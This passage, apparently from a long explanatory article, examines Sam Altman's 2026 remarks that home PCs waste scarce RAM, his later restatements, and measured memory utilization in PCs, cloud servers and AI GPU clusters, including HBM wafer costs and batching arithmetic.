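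If that's right, Altman had no need to complain, because anyone who doesn't value home memory enough will stop buying it as the price rises. But the same reasoning also weakens his critics' case. It implies that when a cloud company outbids a PC maker for a batch of chips, the chips are worth more in the cloud, and that gamers who object are only objecting to being outbid.

One weakness in the reply is that it applies only to people who buy at today's prices. Someone who bought 64 gigabytes before the shortage never had to decide whether it was worth today's price. In theory they face that choice every day, since they could sell two modules to another PC owner, but very few people will open up a working computer to do that.

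The bigger weakness is that prices reflect how much money people have as well as how much they want something. A student for whom $400 is a month's food might get far more out of the memory than a company spending its investors' billions, but the company will outbid the student. An extra dollar matters more to some bidders than to others, so the highest bidder isn't necessarily the one who would benefit most.

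An AI company's bid for memory is also partly a bet on profits several years away, so the price it will pay depends on how hopeful its investors are. Windows Central complained that AI companies haven't found a business model that can make money. If that turns out to be true, they have been paying more for memory than it was worth, and some of the chips should have gone elsewhere. Prices also leave out the harms on Salomons's list when they fall on people who are neither buying nor selling memory, such as the illustrator who loses work.

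When OpenAI outbids a gamer for RAM, some of that memory may end up serving people with far less money than the gamer has. Anyone building a PC with 64 gigabytes of RAM in 2026 is well off by the world's standards, and many people who use a chatbot for free own a phone and no computer. But these users rely on OpenAI to bid for them, and it will do so only as long as it expects to make money from it.

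## How Altman restated his position in November

Five days after the Cheeky Pint episode came out, people were still bringing up RAM under Altman's posts on other subjects. One user replied to a post about humans staying in charge of the future of AI with a picture of a cardboard box trap, propped up on one side with a trail of memory modules leading to it, and called to Sam to come closer. The description comes from 凤凰网's *奥特曼回应内存分配言论争议* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. When another user asked Altman whether he would rename himself "Ram Altman", he answered "ok yeah" and changed his display name.

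Altman also defended himself. He wrote that he did "want the world to have tons of memory" and wanted people to put as much of it as they liked in their computers, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists*. He complained that people had taken his comments out of context, and said he had long argued for a big increase in the world's memory production. Free Press Journal adds that he sounded frustrated by the reaction. In another reply, he told people he hoped they would have lots of memory and said the world should make more, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼回应内存言论争议* (2026).

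Reports give different dates for Altman's reply to his critics because he posted it late in the evening in California. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the ID of the Altman post that Free Press Journal links to gives a time of 9:08 pm Pacific on Tuesday 3 November. It was then 12:08 am on 4 November on the US east coast, 10:38 am in India and 1:08 pm in Beijing, so Indian and Chinese outlets wrote that he had answered his critics on 4 November.

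The new name lasted one night. It was in place by 10:35 pm Pacific, when an Indian user joked about it in a post that Free Press Journal also links to. By 8 am Pacific (11 am Eastern) on Wednesday, Altman's profile said "Sam Altman" again, according to 凤凰网's account of the Business Insider report. He gave no reason for changing it back, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The joke was especially popular in India because Ram is also the hero of the Hindu epic the Ramayana, and a big-budget film adaptation was due in cinemas on 5 November. Free Press Journal collected posts from people who thought, or pretended to think, that Altman was promoting the film.

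### The Semafor interview

Altman returned to the subject on Monday 16 November, when Reed Albergotti interviewed him on stage at Silicon Valley & The World, an event held by the news site Semafor. Constantin reports in *‘Heroes have flaws’* (2026) that they also discussed whether Jensen Huang should return to run Nvidia and when OpenAI might sell shares to the public.

GamesRadar+ quotes Altman as saying, "I want people to have a lot of RAM." He began to say that everybody should buy a lot of it, then corrected himself mid-sentence to say that everybody should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer". The correction matters because the shortage would get worse if everybody bought a lot of RAM in 2026, whereas being able to buy it only requires that shops have it at an affordable price. He also called "home tinkering" great.

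He then said that people had misinterpreted his October comment, but that "there is a true part of it". As long as memory is short, he argued, the best arrangement is for people to share it and keep it "working 100% of the time", instead of leaving it in somebody's "edge device", where it is sometimes off. (An edge device is a computer or phone at the user's end of the network, as opposed to a server in a data center.)

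But he qualified this. He said it was the optimal thing "whether or not we'll decide to do it", because there are other considerations, such as people being able to run AI models at home. He also said that optimal use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision".

Bentley (2026) covered the interview for PC Gamer the next day in *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*. According to the headline, Altman was speaking "weeks after seeming to say the opposite". "Seeming" is accurate because the two positions are compatible, though not obviously so.

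### The three statements side by side

The table compares what Altman said on the podcast, on X and at the Semafor event, as far as the press has quoted or described it.

| Claim | Podcast, 29 October | X, 3–4 November | Semafor, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a shortage, home computers are a poor place for DRAM | Yes, "quite terrible" | Not withdrawn | Yes, in milder words |
| How much of the time home memory is in use | 5% | No figure | No figure, only "sometimes off" |
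| How busy shared memory would be | "Maximum utilization" | No figure | "100% of the time" |
| People should be able to have plenty of RAM | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| The world should make more memory | Explained why makers build slowly | Yes | Not in the quoted passages |
| Running AI at home is worth something | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The most efficient use should decide who gets memory | Implied | Not mentioned | "Maybe" not |

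Altman never took back the October argument. 凤凰网 pointed out on 4 November that he had not denied in his posts that data centers make fuller use of memory. He had changed the subject from who should get the existing supply to how large the supply should be. Twelve days later he made the October argument again, without the word "terrible".

The 5% figure no longer appears in the quoted passages, and Altman did not correct or explain it. Instead, he gave a figure for the shared pool, but that figure is hard to take literally because demand for the pool rises and falls over the day. He may have meant it as the ideal that sharing aims at, in which case it is no stronger than "maximum utilization". If he meant it to describe data centers, it needs evidence that he did not give.

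The last row shows the biggest change. The October argument depended on the premise that a scarce thing should go where people will use it most, and at Semafor Altman said that this may not be the right way to decide. Without that premise, his remaining claim is that a given amount of memory is in use for more hours when people share it. A gamer can accept that and still see nothing wrong with buying another module, just as someone can accept that buses carry more people per litre of fuel and still drive to work.

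This concession goes further than anything he wrote on X, but hardly anyone noticed it. PC Gamer and GamesRadar+ both built their headlines on his line about wanting people to have a lot of RAM, which he had already said two weeks before. That was partly understandable, since he was speaking off the cuff, qualified the concession with a "maybe", and then defended the efficient option.

The concession also requires little of Altman. He talked about what "we'll decide", but no single group decides where the world's memory goes. Memory makers sell to whoever offers them the best terms, and OpenAI and its suppliers are among the highest bidders. If Altman came to believe that home computers deserve as much memory as data centers, his company would still want to buy all it could, and gamers would pay the same prices. The concession matters to the argument over whether people ought to feel bad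 about their RAM, but it probably doesn't affect whether they can afford it.

### The complaint about context

The October coverage tended to leave out two parts of the context. Altman had been talking about people who expect to run AI models at home, and he was describing a time of shortage.

Putting back the first does change the meaning and makes Altman's argument much stronger, so he has a fair grievance on this point. Even articles about his clarification left it out. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says ‘I want you to have so much RAM’* quotes the podcast "for full context", but the quotation starts after his remarks on local models and skips the clause about memory being in use 5% of the time. Its summary says he criticized people for "using RAM sticks in their home PCs", the same mistake as in TechRadar's earlier headline.

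Oddly, Altman made little use of the missing context. In the posts that the press quoted, he said that he wanted people to have as much memory as they liked, and did not give the obvious reply that he had been talking about local inference. His statement was new, because a listener could not have inferred it even from the whole passage on 29 October.

The second piece of context, the shortage, explains how both statements can be true. In the same way, a city official could say that second homes are a terrible use of scarce housing, then say a week later, after an outcry, that people should own as many houses as they like and the city should build more. These remarks are consistent because the first is about existing houses, while the second is about houses that might be built. But the second remark doesn't help a family looking for somewhere to live this year, and people with a holiday cottage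 would suspect that the official still disapproves of second homes.

PC owners objected to what Altman thought should happen while memory is scarce, but his posts on X were about what he wanted once the shortage ends. Although he had complained of being quoted out of context, he repeated the claim when he discussed the shortage again at Semafor, confirming that PC owners had understood the core of his view.

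Altman's complaint is fair against the headlines that claimed he was coming for people's RAM or calling them hoarders. It is not fair against critics who answered his argument, such as Freedman, who questioned whether busy memory is worth more than idle memory, or Salomons, who asked whether more AI is a good thing. Hearing the whole conversation would have changed very little in their criticism. Altman himself moved from "out of context" to "misinterpreted", a milder and more accurate complaint, and admitted that part of the remark was true.

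### An unconvincing remedy

TechRadar was unconvinced by Altman's call for more production and asked whether he was clarifying his comments "or just trying to save face". He could have been doing both, as he may have wanted the world to make more memory and also been glad to have something agreeable to say during the backlash.

TechRadar's doubt about the remedy is reasonable, whatever one thinks of Altman's motives. New memory plants take years to build, so a call for more production in November 2026 won't help anyone who needs a computer in 2027. Altman also didn't say who should pay for the plants or what would happen to the extra chips. If AI companies want as much memory as they can get, they may take most of the new supply too, and PC owners will still have to compete with them for chips even with the larger supply.

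Altman would have called for more memory production even if he cared nothing for PC owners, because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of memory and more production would make it cheaper. The proposal is still about the only one in the dispute that would benefit both sides, and few gamers seem to oppose it. But because of that shared benefit, readers can't infer from it whether his views on home computers have changed. Until production rises, OpenAI and gamers are still competing for the same chips.

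### Had he said it before?

Altman's claim to have long argued for more memory is partly true, depending on how broadly "memory" is defined. In February 2024, more than two and a half years before the podcast, he wrote on X that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centers than people were planning to build. The press was then reporting that he wanted to raise trillions of dollars for that purpose. His post was about infrastructure for AI, though, and didn't single out memory.

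Altman became much more specific in October 2025, when he signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix in Seoul. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* reports that the letters set a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which analysts put at roughly 40% of the world's supply. On those figures, the industry was producing about 2.25 million wafers a month (900,000 ÷ 0.4). To supply OpenAI in full without taking anything from other customers, it would have needed to produce 3.15 million, or 40% more.

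A request of that size amounts to a request for more factories, and Altman can reasonably cite it as evidence that he wanted production to grow. But according to The Deep Dive, the letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy any chips or the makers to deliver any. That weakens the evidence, because a company deciding whether to spend tens of billions of dollars on a plant would rather have a customer who has promised to pay. None of the requested memory was meant for home computers, and if the makers didn't expand, filling the request would move memory from everybody else to OpenAI.

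OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference in Washington on 24 March 2026 that memory and energy were both possible bottlenecks for AI infrastructure. "Right now, it's memory," he said, adding that in the past it had been power, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026). This shows that the company knew about the problem seven months before the podcast, but the remarks were Lightcap's, not Altman's, and described a shortage that hurt OpenAI.

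Altman had therefore been asking for more chips for years, and for more memory for at least a year. The reason he gave in November 2026, that people should be able to fill their own computers with memory, seems to be new.

Albergotti's interview with Altman at the Semafor event also touched on reports that Altman had spoken to Samsung executives about double counting. Altman said that many companies now design AI chips, and that many of them expect to sell most of what they make to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He said those buyers won't need everything the suppliers together plan to sell them, which a memory maker might hear as advice to be careful.

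According to Constantin, Altman was talking about AI chips, but each of those chips needs HBM. If OpenAI intended to buy a million processors, for example, and four suppliers each hoped to sell it 600,000, they might together order enough memory for 2.4 million. Samsung would be unwise to build a plant for the extra 1.4 million, because those sales would never happen. Altman added that the data-center build-out itself was solid, so he was saying that some of the orders were duplicates, not that anyone should stop building.

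## How much of their memory PCs and data centers use

Nobody can check Altman's 5% figure without first deciding what it is 5% of. The Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz reported it in two ways in *A PC-k memóriája kihasználatlan* (2026). According to the summary, owners use 5% of their DRAM capacity, but according to the article, they use their DRAM 5% of the time. These are very different claims, and the figure could have at least one other meaning.

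### Three meanings of 5%

Suppose a PC has 32 gigabytes of RAM and its owner sits at it for three hours a day. During those hours, programs occupy 60% of the memory, or 19.2 gigabytes. For ten minutes of the three hours, the owner runs a small language model. (All these numbers are invented.)

How much the PC's memory is used depends on what "used" means. The PC is on with somebody at it for 3 hours a day, or 12.5% of the time. While the PC is on, its memory is 60% full. It runs AI models for ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time.

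Altman said "time", which rules out the 60% but leaves the other two open.

None of the three is much use for a comparison with data centers, because researchers usually report how full a data center's memory is, averaged around the clock. To put the PC on the same scale, one has to combine hours and fullness:

average share of capacity in use = share of the day in use × share of capacity occupied during those hours

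For this PC, that is 12.5% × 60% = 7.5%. Its owner uses 57.6 of the 768 gigabyte-hours of memory (32 × 24) available each day.

With two hours of use a day instead of three, the result is 5%. Altman's number is therefore reasonable for a home computer in light use, although there is no sign that he calculated it this way. An office PC used for eight hours a day, with the same share of its memory filled, comes to 20%.

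The calculation leaves out sleep mode. A sleeping PC keeps its RAM powered so that the owner's work reappears immediately when the PC wakes. Its memory may be 60% full all night, though nobody is using the PC. Counting that as use would give a figure near 60% for the whole day, which a PC owner arguing against Altman could plausibly defend.

### Free memory and available memory

Even the 60% figure is hard to observe on a real computer, because the operating system fills spare RAM with copies of opened files until very little is empty. These copies make up most of the difference between "free" and "available" memory.

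On the example PC, programs hold 19.2 gigabytes. Suppose that file copies take up another 10.8 gigabytes and the last 2 are empty. Linux would report 2 gigabytes as "free" and up to 12.8 as "available". The memory is 94% full if everything that isn't free counts as used, and 60% full if only memory that can't be freed on demand counts. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 94% figure could conclude that the PC badly needed an upgrade.

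Windows works in a similar way. The "available" memory shown in its Task Manager includes file copies on "standby". Windows also loads parts of frequently used programs before the owner opens them.

The file copies become less useful as they pile up, because the system soon keeps copies of files that nobody will open again that day. Most people wouldn't notice losing several gigabytes of these copies.

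Programs often hold more memory than they need. A browser may have a dozen tabs open that the user hasn't looked at for hours, and the system counts all their memory as occupied. If the machine runs short, it can compress that data or move it to the drive. A strict count of the memory the user needs at a given moment would be well below 60%.

Holwerda's mocking example fits the capacity reading of Altman's figure fairly well. In *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (2026), on the technology site OSnews, he wrote that he was installing a 32-bit operating system on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, "just because I can". That system can use only 4 gigabytes, so the laptop would never use more than about 6% of its capacity.

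### What games show

The gaming press replied that gamers fill their RAM. Duncan Robertson joked in GamesRadar+ that if Altman had used RAM in only 5% of the gaming PCs he had tried to build, he couldn't have had much success. Robertson then conceded that Altman was probably thinking of inactive or older computers, not active players' machines. That charitable reading is unlikely, since Altman was discussing people who want to run new AI models, and few of them would choose an old or inactive computer.

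The objection has a sound basis. Large games need a lot of memory, and many players also stream, record and keep a browser open. *PC RAM prices are so high that gaming PCs with 32GB* (2026), an article reposted by 1001rss, warns that 16 gigabytes may not be enough to do all of this at once and recommends 32. A player who does might well use most of the memory in a 32-gigabyte PC.

But this evidence shows how full the memory gets during play, not how many hours a day people play. If a player fills 28 of the 32 gigabytes for three hours every evening, the memory is 87.5% full for 12.5% of the day, an average of 11%. To average 50%, they would have to play for almost 14 hours a day. Robertson's claim that gamers use their RAM is therefore compatible with Altman's claim that it sits idle for most of the day.

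Surveys don't help much, because they count how much memory people have installed rather than how much they use. The best known is the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and it is unreliable even for installed memory. The share of PCs with 32 gigabytes dropped by 20.31% in the March 2026 survey, according to 1001rss. In September, 32 gigabytes overtook 16 as the most common amount, and in October its share fell by more than five percentage points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*. Tyson, who wrote that report, wondered whether the shortage was finally reaching players. Hunt (2026), in *Steam's September hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices*, had doubted that everyone had suddenly rushed to buy memory at the height of a price crisis. That doubt seems right, and it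 applies to the October fall too. Millions of people don't add memory to their computers one month and remove it the next, so changes in who answers the survey are a likelier cause.

The best evidence would be a log of memory use from a large sample of home computers. Researchers collected something similar from networked university workstations in the 1990s, hoping to lend one machine's spare memory to a program running on another. Acharya and Setia (1998) estimated how much of the memory in such a network was idle, how the idle memory was spread across the machines, and how long it stayed idle. The duration matters because a program can't do much with borrowed memory that the owner will want back in half a minute. Workstations at the time usually had plenty of spare memory, even while somebody was typing.

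Those machines typically had tens of megabytes of memory, less than one browser tab may use now, so the old results are poor evidence about PCs in 2026. Altman's 5% is a plausible guess, but there doesn't seem to be a good recent public study of home computers to check it against.

### How servers end up with memory nobody can rent

Data centers have been studied far more closely than PCs, mostly by people who work in them and want to reduce waste. Cloud companies divide each ordinary server into virtual machines, or VMs. A customer who rents a VM gets a fixed number of processor cores and a fixed amount of memory, which other customers can't use even if it is empty.

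*Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes three kinds of idle memory. The company may keep some unrented so that customers who need more can have it at once. Customers may rent memory and not use it. And some memory may be what engineers call stranded, meaning it can't be rented because the server has run out of something else, usually processor cores.

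A server with 64 cores and 320 gigabytes of memory has 5 gigabytes per core. If every customer rents a VM with 4 gigabytes per core, all the cores are in use once customers have rented 256 gigabytes. Nobody can rent the other 64 gigabytes, a fifth of the total, because a VM needs at least one core.

More memory is stranded as customers rent more of the cores. In *Pond*, Li, Berger and colleagues (2022) tracked 100 clusters of Azure servers for 75 days. Where customers had rented 75% of the cores, 6% of the memory was stranded on average. At about 85% of cores, it was over 10%. In the worst 5% of cases, during busy periods, it reached 25%.

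Reidys and colleagues got a higher figure from two weeks of data on over a million VMs and thousands of servers, recorded in May 2024. For each moment, they calculated how many more VMs of the most common type, with 4 gigabytes per core, would fit on each server before it ran out of some resource. On average, 18% of the memory would have been left over. The higher figure may reflect the method rather than an increase in stranding since the earlier study, because the calculation treats every server as full, and Li and colleagues had already found more stranding on fuller servers.

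Some later papers give higher figures. According to *Aquifer* (2026), stranding can waste 25–35% of installed memory at Azure. That roughly matches the original measurements for bad days but is well above the averages.

Google researchers disputed that there was much of a problem. According to *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024), a survey of the technology, they analyzed records from Google's and Azure's servers and concluded that even a simple method of packing VMs onto servers leaves little memory unused, because modern servers are so much larger than most VMs. Microsoft researchers disagree, and part of the dispute is whether it pays to build hardware that lets several servers share one pool of memory. Li and colleagues, who proposed this hardware, estimated that it would reduce Azure's need for DRAM by 7%, a modest amount that would still save a large cloud company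 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Customers leave much of the memory they rent unused, regardless of who is right about packing. Li and colleagues found that about half of Azure's VMs never used half the memory their customers had paid for. Even in the cluster with the least waste, most VMs left more than a fifth of their memory unused.

*MemExchange* (2026) compiles figures showing that overall server memory use is 42–65% in Alibaba's data centers, below 60% in Google's cloud, and about 24% in Alibaba's systems for scientific and other heavy computing. The main reasons it gives are that workloads fluctuate and that customers rent enough memory for their busiest moments. People likewise buy 32 gigabytes for a home computer to cover their busiest moments.

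A cloud company could try to save memory by giving one customer's spare memory to another whose busy time falls at a different hour, which is roughly what Altman's argument requires. Reidys and colleagues calculated the savings for a representative cluster. Compared with setting aside each VM's all-time peak, adjusting the amounts every six hours would save about 15% of the memory, and adjusting them every five minutes with perfect foresight would save about 18%. Five-minute adjustments with perfect foresight would also save 34% of processor capacity.

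The saving on memory is smaller because a running program tends to keep its memory even when idle. In half of the long-running VMs, memory use varied by less than 10 percentage points. Sharing among home users could save more, because their PCs are off or asleep for much of the day and most of these servers never are. But once people's work has moved to the cloud, someone has to close their programs when they stop working. Otherwise the programs continue to occupy memory, as they do in a sleeping PC.

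### Memory on AI servers

Most published measurements of AI servers cover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of their AI processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs), because that memory is the most expensive to leave empty.

*FlexPipe* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured two groups of GPUs at Alibaba for two weeks. Memory was 43% full on average in a cluster of 468 GPUs that ran only inference, and 51% full in a cluster of 1,175 GPUs that also trained models. In the inference cluster, half of the readings were below 29%, while the top 5% were above 99%. The GPUs used a smaller share of their computing capacity than of their memory, 17% in the inference cluster and 24% in the other.

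The company left so much idle because requests come in bursts and a service can't answer them until the model is in memory. One model in the study, with 66 billion parameters, took 47 seconds to load when engineers split it into four parts. Few users will wait that long for a reply to begin, so the operators kept about 75% of their past peak capacity switched on at all times. Lin and colleagues designed a system that loads models in smaller pieces, and in one deployment it cut this reserve to 30% of the peak.

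Other figures for inference are close to these. *gKSM* (2026) reports a day of data from another Alibaba service, where customers run their own private models. Memory was about 50% full on average for each running copy of a model. *Harvest*, by Gopal and Kaffes (2026), cites a figure of 42% from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which rose to 48% after the company let different jobs share a GPU. Gopal and Kaffes also analyzed records from 2020 covering 6,500 Alibaba GPUs and found that 68% of the machines were using no more than a fifth of their GPU memory.

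Training can fill much more of the memory. In 2023, Hu and colleagues traced two clusters that developers used to build language models (*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, 2024). In one, called Kalos, half of the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory occupied. Kalos mostly ran training jobs, each spread over hundreds of GPUs. Engineers can plan such a job to fit the hardware because it doesn't depend on unpredictable customer demand.

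The ordinary DRAM in the same servers, however, stayed less than half full. Each Kalos server had two terabytes of it, as much as 64 desktops with 32 gigabytes each. This kind of DRAM competes most directly with PC memory for wafers. The usage figure may be out of date, because conversation caches now often outgrow the GPUs' own memory and operators move the overflow into ordinary DRAM. *LMCache* (2025) reports this from data that users of one caching program agreed to share.

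The lowest GPU memory use was at Princeton University, where Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, took readings from 319 GPUs ten times a second over ten days in the fall of 2024. On average, 16% of the GPU memory was in use, and more than 70% of the 7,399 jobs used less than a fifth of the memory they had. Chemists and chemical engineers accounted for most of the reserved time and computer scientists for only 5%, so the study has little to do with chatbots. People still had to wait for these shared GPUs because the system gave each job whole GPUs, however little of them it needed. The typical single-GPU job waited nearly two hours, and jobs that needed several GPUs waited about two days.

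Occupied memory is as hard to interpret on a GPU as it is on a PC. Popular programs for serving language models reserve most of a GPU's memory for conversation caches when they start, and hold it even when there are no conversations. A model's weights take up the same amount of memory whether or not anyone is using the model. Some of the occupied memory may also hold duplicate data, which *gKSM* is a method for removing.

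Data centers could also look bad if judged by how much of the time they use their memory, as Altman judged PCs. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that nearly 90% of jobs on Polaris, an American research supercomputer, were reading or writing GPU memory for less than a quarter of the time they ran. This test is harsh on both data centers and PCs, because memory can be useful while it only holds data, such as a half-written document.

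### How far the cloud is from "maximum utilization"

The table gives the main figures as the average share of memory capacity in use around the clock, a measure that suits both PCs and data centers. The exception is Kalos, for which the available figure covers memory use in only the fuller half of the GPUs.

| Memory | Share of capacity in use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Example PC, two hours a day | 5% | Invented example |
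| Example PC, three hours a day | 7.5% | Invented example |
| Gaming PC, nearly full for three hours a day | 11% | Invented example |
| Princeton research GPUs | 16% | Sheinberg and colleagues |
| ByteDance GPUs | 42%, later 48% | Gopal and Kaffes |
| Alibaba GPUs, inference only | 43% | Lin and colleagues |
| Alibaba GPUs, inference and training | 51% | Lin and colleagues |
| Alibaba data centers | 42–65% | *MemExchange* |
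| Google's cloud | Below 60% | *MemExchange* |
| Kalos GPUs, mostly training | Over 75% on half of them | Hu and colleagues |

Altman is right that data centers use a larger share of their memory than home PCs do. Even Princeton's GPUs had a larger share in use than the gaming PC does, and a commercial cloud at 50% keeps each gigabyte occupied nearly seven times as much as the PC that is used three hours a day. He is wrong if he meant that data centers come close to full use. Commercial clouds have typically left around half their memory empty, and none of the systems in the table reaches the "100% of the time" he mentioned at the Semafor event.

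The gap between home and cloud is also smaller than the twenty-fold saving from ideal sharing. An hour of home use would have to be worth about seven times as much as an hour of cloud use to make up for the idle time, or two and a half times as much on an office PC used eight hours a day.

OpenAI's servers could be much fuller than any of these. Nearly all the measurements date from before the 2026 shortage, and a company that can't get enough memory has a strong reason to use what it has fully. A very popular model also has a steadier stream of users than the mixture of small services on Alibaba's clusters. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so outsiders can say only that Altman's claim about the cloud would require OpenAI to use its memory far more fully than Alibaba, ByteDance and Microsoft did.

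If a data center isn't using all its memory, it already has some of the extra memory it wants. Raising average use from 50% to 60% would put as much additional memory to work as buying 20% more and still using only half of the total. Fuller servers have less room for sudden surges in demand, though, and customers notice when responses slow down. But at Princeton, where most jobs needed less than a fifth of a GPU's memory, buying more memory for each GPU would have done almost nothing for the people waiting to run jobs.

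## Whether memory meant for PCs could serve AI better

Altman's argument depends on memory sitting idle in people's homes. It also depends on AI companies being able to get that memory, or the wafers that would otherwise have become PC memory, and doing more with each gigabyte than someone running a model at home would.

### Why home modules are no use to a data center

A desktop DDR5 module doesn't fit in a server, because server modules have their notch in a different place and run on a different supply voltage. Laptops use smaller modules or have their memory soldered to the board. Home modules also hold too little. Even if 32-gigabyte modules did fit, a server with 24 slots would have only 768 gigabytes, about half the memory per CPU in the newest AI racks.

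Servers also need error correction, because stored bits occasionally flip between one and zero. Server modules have extra chips for check bits, usually 8 or 16 for every 64 bits of data, which the server uses to find and correct a flipped bit. DDR5 chips correct some errors internally, but most desktop modules have no check bits to protect data on its way to the processor. This rarely matters at home. If a 32-gigabyte PC had one such error a year (an invented rate), a data center with 100,000 times as much memory would have one about every five minutes.

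Speed is the biggest obstacle to using PC memory with AI processors. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, delivers at least 12 times as much data per second as a DDR5 module, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair. An AI processor that had to read a model from desktop modules would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

In principle, a workshop could unsolder the chips from PC memory modules and mount them on server modules. But it would have to buy the PC modules one or two at a time, from people who mostly want to keep them.

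### How makers redirect wafers

Memory makers can shift future production from PCs to AI much more easily. Desktop and server DDR5 use such similar chips that a maker can often decide which modules to put them in after the wafers are finished. Low-power DRAM has its own chip design, so the maker has to choose it before production starts, but most of the machines are the same. HBM also has its own design and needs extra production lines to stack the chips.

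A wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, so a maker that wants to earn as much as possible would choose HBM only if it sold for more than three times as much per gigabyte. The cost of stacking raises that threshold further. In August 2026, HBM sold for about five times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. If the price of DDR5 then doubled while contracts held the price of HBM steady, HBM would sell for only two and a half times as much per gigabyte, and the same wafer would earn more as DDR5.

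Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In June, Korean media reported that SK hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). A month later, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly using their flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other conventional memory while still making all the HBM they had promised (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). Such promises limit how much capacity a maker can shift. Micron had allocated all its 2026 HBM supply to customers before the year began (S&P Global, 2026).

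*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, links the shortages across industries to AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But PC owners gained little when makers shifted capacity away from HBM, because much of that capacity went to servers.

### What a gigabyte of HBM costs in wafers

Micron's latest estimate is that HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design there, gave the figure at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026. Asked whether newer parts were narrowing the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better". That figure is for HBM3E, so the ratio for HBM4 is probably higher.

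Most of the extra area is used to increase speed. A DRAM chip stores its data in banks, which can work in parallel. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 chip, according to Tom's Hardware, and all those banks need data paths, power lines and room for the vertical wiring. One HBM3E chip can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 from a DDR5 chip.

HBM accounts for only part of the wafer area used for an AI server's memory. In Nvidia's newest racks, each ordinary processor works with two AI processors, which have 288 gigabytes of HBM each. HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, so their combined 576 gigabytes use as much as 1,728 gigabytes of DDR5. The ordinary processor also has 1.5 terabytes of low-power DRAM, which takes about as much area per gigabyte as DDR5. Memory for the three processors therefore uses enough wafer area to supply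 about 100 desktops with 32 gigabytes each, and the low-power DRAM accounts for nearly half of that area.

The low-power share may grow. According to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, wider use of SOCAMM, a small removable module, would give Micron more data-center business beyond HBM. These modules contain low-power DRAM, so phone and laptop makers are competing with AI companies for it too.

### One copy of the model for a hundred users

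At home, the processor reads all the weights it needs to produce one token for one person, and reading them takes much longer than the arithmetic. A data center can read the weights once to compute the next token in many conversations, which is called batching. Batching saves time, and sharing one copy of the weights among users also saves memory.

A model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each needs 30 gigabytes of memory for its weights. If each conversation needs another 2 gigabytes for its cache, a home user needs 32 gigabytes just to run the model. A server running it for 100 people at once needs 30 + (100 × 2) = 230 gigabytes, or 2.3 gigabytes per person, about one-fourteenth of what the home user needs.

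server memory per user = weights ÷ number of users + cache

Adding users brings the first term close to zero but doesn't reduce the second. The saving is 6.4-fold with ten people on the server, and it would still be less than 16-fold with a million spread over many large servers.

Longer conversations reduce the saving much more. The table uses the same model and 100 users, and varies only the cache size. The last column accounts for HBM needing three times as much wafer as DDR5 for the same capacity. It assumes the server keeps everything in HBM and the home PC uses DDR5.

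| Cache per conversation | Home PC | Server, per user | Saving in gigabytes | Saving in wafer area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 32 GB | 2.3 GB | 14-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 5 GB | 35 GB | 5.3 GB | 6.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10 GB | 40 GB | 10.3 GB | 3.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 30 GB | 60 GB | 30.3 GB | 2-fold | None (server uses 50% more) |

Once each conversation needs about 15 gigabytes of cache, the server uses as much wafer area per user as the home PC. With some models, agents that work for hours can need that much cache. Operators can avoid part of this by moving idle caches into ordinary DRAM, and many newer models store much less per token than the 2024 model described earlier.

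The server needs that ordinary DRAM anyway. With 2.6 gigabytes of low-power DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM, as in Nvidia's new racks, each user in the 2-gigabyte example accounts for 6.9 gigabytes' worth of wafer for HBM and another 6 for ordinary DRAM. The total is about 13, which reduces the 14-fold saving to 2.5-fold.

Sharing memory among people who use the model at different times further reduces the memory needed, since all these figures count only people using it at the same moment. If 40% of owners are active at the busiest time, there are 2.5 home PCs for every active user. Together those PCs contain 80 gigabytes, while the cloud needs the equivalent of 13 gigabytes to serve that user, about a sixth as much.

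### Faster memory and bigger models

HBM also makes up for some of its wafer cost by letting chips finish work sooner. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which argues for running AI on local machines, a 70-billion-parameter model with half-byte weights takes up 38 gigabytes and produces 10 to 11 tokens a second on Apple's M4 Max chip. Nvidia's H100 produces about 90, but it costs twenty times as much and draws forty times the power. On those numbers, the Apple machine looks like the better buy.

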